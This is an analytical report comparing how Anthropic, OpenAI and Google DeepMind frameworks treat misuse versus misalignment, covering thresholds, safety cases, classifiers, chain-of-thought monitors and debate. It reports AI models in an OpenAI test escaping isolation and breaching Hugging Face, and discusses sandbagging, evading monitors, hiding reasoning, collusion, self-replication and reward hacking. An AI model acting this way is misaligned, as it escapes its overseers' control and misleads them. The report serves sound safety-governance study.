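# Misuse Safeguards and Misalignment Mitigations in Frontier AI Developers' Safety Plans

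## What misuse and misalignment mean, and what developers publish about them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, plan for severe harm from both misuse and misalignment. An example of misuse is a user asking a model for help with a weapon. An example of misalignment is a model at work inside the company secretly doing something its developer has forbidden, without anyone telling it to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have published plans for both. On the usual account, they have written rules for misuse that require certain protections once a model can do certain things, but have mostly described research for misalignment. Observers disagree about how much this difference matters, and some doubt that it is as large as it looks.

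Both risks already exist. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which models got past the controls isolating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

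### Who the adversary is

The clearest definitions of misuse and misalignment are in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind researchers' plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse is when a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, and misalignment is when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.

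Some harms involve no adversary. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, can deal with most mistakes. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Mistakes and structural risks are both outside the paper's scope.

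Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They include models that have learned an "instinctive" bias, models that training has led to treat a harmful action as good, and models that make no attempt to hide what they do. Misalignment is therefore a broader category than deception. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a shorter companion piece, gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold, which the person making the request never intended.

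The reason to sort risks by adversary rather than by type of damage is that the defences differ. A developer can refuse a dangerous user, vet them or cut off their account, but none of that helps when the problem originates in the model itself. The categories can also combine, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Shah and colleagues would use the defences for both risks in such a case, and they leave open whether combinations need defences of their own.

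Some of the defences against misuse and misalignment also overlap. Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment first aims to train a model with the right goals. In case that fails, the second line of defence is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a security team treats an employee who might be working for someone else. This calls for monitoring and access control, which are also in the plan against misuse.

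### Safety frameworks and research agendas

Developers publish these plans in two forms. One is the safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the history of these frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published theirs. All twelve describe safeguards on the use of a released model and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Most cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer deal with models that could replicate on their own or deceive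 their developers.

A research agenda is a developer's account of the technical problems it means to solve and the methods it is trying. The paper by Shah and colleagues is one, and they call their approach exploratory. They write that Google DeepMind puts its misuse strategy into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, under which the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards if it has them, while the misalignment strategy "begins with attaining good oversight", which they describe as a key focus area for the whole field. Good oversight means being able to judge a model's work even when the model is more capable than the person judging. Safety frameworks and research agendas overlap somewhat, since the Frontier Safety Framework also has capability levels for misalignment.

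### How a threshold rule works

A threshold rule is a developer's promise that, if a model turns out to have a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

A developer starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm with an AI system and how. For biological weapons, a common threat model involves a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise. The developer then tests whether a model supplies that expertise. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

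The threshold is the level of ability at which the threat model becomes realistic enough to act on. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold in biology at meaningfully helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. No test measures such a threshold directly, so Shah and colleagues map each threshold to a score on a set of evaluations.

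The requirements at the threshold depend on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys such a model. Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so safeguards must already be working during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

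The last step is to check that the safeguards are good enough. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, tries to get dangerous help from the protected model. Real attackers may put in far more effort than a company's testers, so Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version of them. Under most frameworks, work stops if the safeguards fall short. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

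All of this depends on the capability test, and a careless test can make a model look safer than it is. In a review of its first year under its policy, still posted on its page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

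### Safety cases, inability and propensity

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. An inability argument is that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm, and capability tests provide the evidence. Once a model has the skill, the developer must instead show that its safeguards hold up against a red team. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers do not yet have a good way to turn that difficulty into an estimate of overall risk.

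Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but AI developers are some way from matching those industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

An inability argument can also work against misalignment, because a model that cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed is fairly safe whatever its goals. Once a model has that ability, the two risks raise different questions. For misuse, a developer can assume that some of its millions of users have bad intent and concentrate on what the model is able to do. For misalignment, the unknown is the model's own intent, or propensity, which means what a model tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, among the things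 a developer might have to show, evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, developers define levels of risk by capability and may also include propensity.

### The safeguards themselves

A safeguard is a measure already in use that lowers the chance or size of a harm. The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has learned general skills and trains it further to refuse harmful requests. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to comply anyway, so developers do not rely on refusal training alone.

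Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that scan what users type and what the main model produces, and flag or block dangerous material. In the plans Anthropic published in October 2024, one classifier would rescore an answer as the model generated it, so it could act before the answer was complete. Slower, more thorough classifiers would review the exchange afterwards.

Access controls limit who can use a dangerous capability, or who can use it with fewer restrictions. Under its plan, Anthropic could loosen safeguards for a partner, such as a safety tester, after checking how trustworthy the partner is and how valuable the work is.

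Weight security protects the model files from theft, because a thief who has the weights can ignore every other safeguard. Anthropic's planned measures included replacing standing access with temporary access, requiring approval from more than one person, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

The terms reinforcement learning and reward hacking come up mainly in connection with misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score highly without doing what the developer wanted.

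Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out step by step before it answers or acts. A monitoring system can search it for signs of forbidden behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that examines this reasoning together with the model's actions and pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Shah and colleagues point out that if a developer also uses the monitor's verdicts to train the model, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour and keep doing it.

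### The three frameworks

Anthropic wrote the first of the three frameworks that matter most here, and all three developers have revised theirs repeatedly.

| Framework | First version | Later versions | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0, October 2024; 2.1, March 2025; 2.2, May 2025; 3.0, February 2026; 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026; 3.3, May 2026 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
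| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Rewrite announced, 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025; 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic's policy has moved from fixed lists of controls towards arguments for safety. Its early versions defined "AI Safety Levels", each with specific required controls. Version 2.0 tied safeguards to particular capabilities. It also dropped a numerical safety margin between a model's tested ability and the danger point, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide the margin should be.

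Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that changed what Anthropic promises. The company had previously committed to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

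The 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety plan sets criteria for which dangers get full treatment. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. OpenAI lists other capabilities as research categories, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and undermining safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

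In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and signs that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability, OpenAI announced another revision of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls it a rewrite and dates most of the existing document to 2023, which somewhat understates the April 2025 revision. OpenAI's own post uses the milder word "evolve", but also says the company needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

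Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Dragan and colleagues write that the version of the framework current in April 2025 had a dedicated section on misalignment, and that two outside research groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, had advised on it. Version 3.1 added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. It also merged the misalignment domain with the one for automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update. The analysis calls the new version an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

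People who compare the misuse and misalignment parts of these plans draw different conclusions. Some see a serious gap, because outsiders can hold a developer to its rules on misuse but not to a research plan on misalignment. Others attribute the difference to misalignment being a younger science, which cannot yet measure a model's tendencies reliably enough to set good thresholds for them. A third group thinks the contrast is overstated, because the frameworks now include provisions on misalignment, and because monitoring, access limits and security help against both hostile users and misaligned models.

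## The view that misuse has commitments and misalignment has only research

On this view, outsiders can check whether a developer follows a rule about misuse. They have no comparable way to check a research agenda, because a developer that sets out to study oversight and makes slow progress has not broken a promise.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a misuse strategy run through the Frontier Safety Framework and a misalignment strategy that starts with better oversight, a contrast that fits this view well. But companies don't make their promises in research papers, so whether the view holds depends on what their safety frameworks require.

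A clause that binds a developer has to specify four things: what triggers it, which safeguard the developer must then have, how to judge whether that safeguard is good enough, and what happens if it isn't. The table below compares five frameworks on these points: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which is version 3.0; its replacement, version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and versions 2.2 (May 2025) and 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a package of protections against misuse and theft. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks protection of the weights by how capable a thief it should withstand.

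| Framework and risk | Trigger | Required safeguard | Test of sufficiency | If the safeguard falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1, misuse | Critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; lower Tracked level for weapons | Safeguards chosen case by case; Security Level 2+ recommended at Critical levels | Internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable; safety case at Critical levels | No external deployment |
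| Google DeepMind 3.0, misalignment | Two exploratory levels of instrumental reasoning | Level 1: monitoring that the company "may" apply. Level 2: future work | None | None |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, misalignment | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness; Critical levels for AI research | Periodic risk assessments at the Tracked level, with more safeguards if needed; Security Level 3 or 4 recommended at Critical levels | Internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable; safety case at Critical levels | No external or high-risk internal deployment |
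| OpenAI version 2, misuse | High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | Misuse safeguards and security controls of "High" standard | Safety Advisory Group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk; leadership decides | No external deployment |
| OpenAI version 2, misalignment | High capability in cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards of "High" standard | Same as for misuse | No large-scale internal deployment |
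| Anthropic 2.2, misuse | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Seven criteria for deployment, four for security | Equivalent stopgaps, or else withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights |
| Anthropic 2.2, misalignment | Ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | "Affirmative case" about misaligned goals; ASL-3 security | Case explains how Anthropic has cut the risks to "acceptable levels" | Spelled out for security only |
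| Anthropic 3.4, misuse | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Strong argument that catastrophic misuse has not become much likelier | No automatic halt |
| Anthropic 3.4, misalignment | Heavy reliance on AI systems that have wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Regular public reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and risk | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage | No automatic halt |

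Every misuse row has a trigger, a kind of protection and some way to judge that protection. Two of the misalignment rows lack much of this. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had no test or consequence for misalignment, and Anthropic now promises protections against weapons but only reports on misalignment. The other misalignment rows are fuller, which is the main problem for the view.

### Google DeepMind: what the merger changed

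In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described two misalignment levels, both about a model's ability to reason towards a goal. At Level 1, a model can use details of the setting it runs in (situational awareness) and get around basic oversight (stealth) well enough that, without extra protections, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors what the model writes, including its reasoning.

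For Level 1, Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor that searches the chain of thought in high-stakes internal uses. It left the response to Level 2 as "future work". It called the whole misalignment section illustrative, and it gave no security level for models at either level. It also left misalignment off its list of risk domains and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Nothing in that section would have blocked the release of a model that reached Level 2.

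Google DeepMind was willing to promise more about misuse, even where it was unsure of the science. It labelled its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" too, and described research on that risk as nascent. Yet this threshold came with a recommended security level, and the general misuse rules applied to it. Those rules required the company to write a safety case and an internal body to find it adequate before any external deployment. This is probably the best evidence in the document for the view that the difference is partly one of will.

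In September 2025, Version 3.0 already had firm rules that covered misalignment, under the heading of machine-learning research. Google DeepMind set two Critical levels there, one for models that have substantially sped up AI progress and one for models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI capabilities. A model at either level needed an approved safety case before external or large-scale internal deployment. The suggested safeguards included monitoring, auditing and alignment training, and evidence about the model's propensity for misalignment was part of the safety case.

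Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine-learning research and kept Level 1 almost word for word as the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, but it requires steps at this level that were all optional in version 3.0. Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. These assessments must cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security infrastructure. If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards. It can release the model, or use it in high-risk internal roles, only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

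The merger left Level 2 without a counterpart, so version 3.1 has no separate threshold for a model that can escape monitoring of its written reasoning. The old misalignment levels were about severe harm, while a Tracked level is for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind now treats misalignment as a potentially severe risk only at the two Critical levels for AI research. A model that could evade every monitor, but had not sped up AI research and could not automate it, would fall under the lighter rules.

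Under the lighter rules for the Tracked level, Google DeepMind does not require a safety case, recommend a security level, or set an alert threshold to warn that a model is approaching that level, as it does for a Critical level. It can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

On two points, though, the misalignment rules in version 3.1 are stricter than the misuse rules. They apply to high-risk internal deployment, whereas Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release. And when the company decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider that other companies' models are just as capable and less protected. Its list of considerations for misalignment safeguards does not include this.

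The harder problem is knowing when a model has reached the new level. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI calls the definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached the level. The reviewer thinks this is arguably the most important new level to get right. The reviewer also complains that the governance section does not identify who can block a deployment, which weakens the misuse rules just as much.

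### OpenAI: two lists and one trigger

In its safety plan, OpenAI treats the two risks more evenly than the other developers do in theirs. It names a malicious user and a misaligned model as two of the main ways a dangerous capability could lead to severe harm, and it lists possible safeguards for each.

The triggers are much less evenly split between misuse and misalignment. OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before external deployment if a model has High capability in biology and chemistry. For High capability in cybersecurity, it requires misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring, and act alone for long periods, could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

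At High capability in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. This is odd, because such a model would do much of a research engineer's work inside the company, and OpenAI's description of the next level, Critical, includes the risk of losing human control over the system. At Critical capability in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had not yet specified them for either misuse or misalignment. This omission came to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model.

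Each list contains claims that OpenAI might make about a deployment, with examples of safeguards that would support each claim and of ways to check it.

| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user: robustness | Refusal training; removing dangerous knowledge from the training data | Resources a red team needs to succeed |
| Malicious user: usage monitoring | Classifiers, human review, account bans | Time taken to patch a new jailbreak |
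| Malicious user: trust-based access | Identity checks, gradual release to wider groups | Signs of abuse as access widens |
| Misaligned model: lack of autonomous capability | None, since the claim rests on capability tests | Tests of whether the model can act alone over long tasks |
| Misaligned model: value alignment | Training values that carry over to new settings | Red team's search for harmful or deceptive actions |
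| Misaligned model: instruction alignment | Training on which instructions take priority | Behaviour in large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Misaligned model: system oversight | AI monitors, human approval of actions, logs that nobody can edit | Share of harmful actions that monitors catch when a red team trains a hostile agent |
| Misaligned model: system architecture | Limits on internet access, credentials and stored memory | Attempts by the model to break weaker versions of the controls |

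The last two rows describe ordinary security engineering, which OpenAI can test much as it tests its misuse safeguards. The claims about values and instructions are more like research aims. If a red team catches a model deceiving people, OpenAI has evidence of misalignment, but it learns less if the red team finds nothing, since the model might behave differently in a situation nobody tried.

OpenAI needs to establish at least one of these claims for each plausible route to severe harm, so it could meet its misalignment standard by containing the model tightly, or by arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm, without settling what the model's values are. This makes the standard easier to meet with present methods, but OpenAI could meet it without learning much about what the model would do with more freedom.

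Neither list commits OpenAI to a particular safeguard, such as a specific classifier, or to a specific refusal rate. The company presents both lists as illustrations, warns that many of the techniques need further research, and reserves the right to choose different safeguards for each launch. OpenAI's only detailed list of requirements is for security, and it includes multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

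The strongest evidence for the view in OpenAI's framework is the split between Tracked and Research Categories. In a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests each covered deployment and prepares safeguards. In a Research Category it develops threat models and better tests, and publishes summaries of its findings where feasible. Four of the five Research Categories are about what a model might do by itself:

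- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that monitor it

In version 2, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research because it thought their threat models were not mature enough. This was a step away from rules, but the fifth Research Category, nuclear and radiological weapons, is a misuse risk that OpenAI moved in the same revision. OpenAI said it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It therefore also applies the research label to misuse when it cannot test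 a capability properly.

Some of the responses that OpenAI suggests for its Research Categories would go beyond research. For the long-range autonomy category, OpenAI would require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category. For the undermining safeguards category, it would require the case for a model's safeguards to hold up against any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI had discovered. However, OpenAI calls these responses "potential" and does not explain how they fit with its main table, where High biological capability requires only misuse safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether a model with High biological capability needs a misalignment report.

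In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers loss of control, meaning the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. It has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, and does complex work about as well as a human expert. A Tier 3 model outperforms leading experts and can work alone for long periods.

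OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It attaches no particular safeguards to them or to the tiers for cyberattacks and weapons. For all four risks, OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, so loss of control has the same formal consequence as misuse. But the document mainly covers released models and covers internal use only in some cases, although a model that escapes oversight could do much of its damage inside the company. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

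### Anthropic: from an affirmative case to a report

Anthropic's promise on misalignment was firmer in 2025 than it is now. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard and develop an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. It was to include evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

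This was a commitment, but a looser one than its counterpart for weapons. To release a model that could significantly help a novice with weapons, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria. For example, it had to demonstrate through red teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and to provide evidence that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic set no comparable criteria for the affirmative case.

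The consequences differed as well. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment or security, it could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete the weights, and it would pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough. The section on these steps does not mention the affirmative case. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic listed an AI system's attempt to subvert its operators' goals among examples of future risks that would lead it to refine the framework.

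Version 3.4 has separate rows for weapons and for misaligned systems, and the difference between them is the clearest asymmetry in the three current frameworks. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve specific protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, red teaming and bug bounties. It may change the details as long as the protections stay at least as strong. For misaligned systems, Anthropic plans to describe in its Risk Reports what its models can do and tend to do, how it monitors them, and how large the overall risk is. This row does not oblige Anthropic to keep any particular monitor or access limit. Its more concrete plans, such as comprehensive logs of critical development work, are in a separate row on automated research.

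The rest of the wording is much the same for both risks. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety and expects to do so itself. It declines to guarantee this for weapons because attackers keep adapting, and for misalignment because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic's reporting duties are also commitments, since it must follow the practices described in each Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures from them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings. The argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report also describes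 safeguards already in use, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. This is close to what version 2.2 called an affirmative case, although Anthropic has dropped the explicit requirement to show that the risk is acceptable.

The consequences have also become softer for both risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research: Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

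These conditions are no longer remote. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause at its own discretion, so a pause does not by itself indicate that either condition applied.

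Anthropic's public safety goals give a smaller example of the same difference. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic removed a misuse goal and an alignment goal from its roadmap on 19 October 2026. The misuse goal, which Anthropic marked complete, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic tested an automated red team against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions it had set for bounty hunters. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings of question and classifier, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had run for weeks or months.

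The alignment goal was to make sure that training and behaviour followed Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public account of how its models should behave. Anthropic had done much of this. It assesses its models against the constitution and publishes the results, and it has tested its methods on models it deliberately made misaligned, though less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best for alignment. So Anthropic knew when it had achieved its misuse goal but was unsure what its alignment goal should be. However, it had also described the misuse goal as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. A research goal can evidently have a deadline and a test that the company can fail, and an alignment goal could in principle have both.

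### How far the texts support the critics

Zach Stein-Perlman sharply criticized OpenAI's clauses in April 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought version 2 was clearly better than the original, which had dealt with alignment in a single sentence he found frustrating, and he welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But he judged version 2 "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", and found its proposed directions for misalignment safeguards concerning.

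*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also raises concerns about the thresholds, particularly the one for cyber capability, because no other category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's main table confirms this. The responses OpenAI suggests for Research Categories might broaden what triggers these safeguards, but a critic can reasonably discount them because OpenAI calls them "potential".

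Stein-Perlman's other main objection fits the view less well because it applies to misuse as much as to misalignment. He points out that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, and he concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". At all three companies, insiders decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's advice, Google DeepMind relies on an unnamed "appropriate governance function", and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports. Outsiders can check whether a promised safeguard exists, but they mostly cannot show that a developer has broken a promise to make it good enough.

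All three developers have made commitments on misalignment that go beyond research. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Google DeepMind must now judge misalignment risk acceptable before it releases a sufficiently stealthy model. It replaced version 3.0 of its framework in April 2026, so criticism based on that version is out of date. Anthropic's current clause is the weakest of the three, but it still requires the company to publish a detailed argument at least twice a year.

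The texts do support a complaint about what triggers misalignment safeguards. When developers firmly require these safeguards, the trigger tends to be a less closely related capability. At OpenAI it is hacking, and at Google DeepMind and in Anthropic's version 2.2 it is the acceleration or automation of AI research. When the trigger is stealth or subterfuge, which are closer to the danger itself, the developer mostly has to produce only an assessment or a report. Google DeepMind's new Tracked level is a partial exception, since the company must add safeguards if its own assessment finds the risk unacceptable. Misuse rules have no such mismatch, because a model triggers them by being able to help a novice make a weapon, and the safeguards are meant to stop it from giving that help.

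## The view that misalignment is a younger science

The usual reply to the critics is that nobody can write a rule that depends on a method that doesn't exist yet. A framework can require a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, because developers know how to build one and a red team can attack it. Requiring proof that a model has the right goals would be pointless, since nobody knows how to produce that proof. On this view, a research agenda accurately describes where the work on misalignment stands. Shah and colleagues present their own plan as a roadmap with many open problems.

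People who hold this view add that a premature rule can do harm by committing developers to the wrong measure. Machine learning has a history of defences that looked good for a few months. In 2018, many papers at a major conference proposed protecting image classifiers by obscuring the information that attackers use to find weak spots. Shah and colleagues recount that by another conference a few months later, researchers had broken six of seven such defences completely and the seventh partly. A safety framework that required those defences would have been out of date within months.

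How much the field's youth excuses depends on how far the research has come. The Google DeepMind agenda includes work on overseeing a model, training it, interpreting its internal workings, and recognizing when an assessment of it may be unreliable.

### Amplified oversight and debate

To train a model, a developer must be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. This gets difficult once the model is better at the task than whoever is checking. Shah and colleagues compare it to a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help check outputs. It aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. A developer who achieved this could train a model on work that no person can check unaided, without rewarding mistakes or tricks that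 only the model can detect.

Google DeepMind planned to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a judge. Suppose a model drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even an expert lawyer would take a very long time to check. A second copy of the model looks for flaws and points to a few lines that don't do what the client wanted. The first copy can defend those lines, and the second can rebut the defence. The judge only has to assess the disputed lines and the arguments about them. Training rewards the copy that wins, so honest work becomes the better strategy if an opponent can reliably find hidden flaws.

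The appeal of debate is partly mathematical. A judge with limited time can check written solutions to many problems the judge could never solve, a class computer scientists call NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The judge follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but perfect debaters consider the whole tree when choosing each step.

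Real debaters don't play perfectly, and debate only works if getting away with a lie is harder than exposing one. Shah and colleagues describe two ways a dishonest debater could avoid being exposed. It could call a claim true in one line of argument and false in another. To prevent this, researchers have proposed a form of cross-examination in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask about the claim again. The dishonest debater could also break a claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error is, and this problem is still unsolved.

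Experiments in 2026 gave debate some support, mainly when the judges were human. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued over pairs of statements, one of which was true, about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges were not experts, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer and the judges could question it, their accuracy did not improve.

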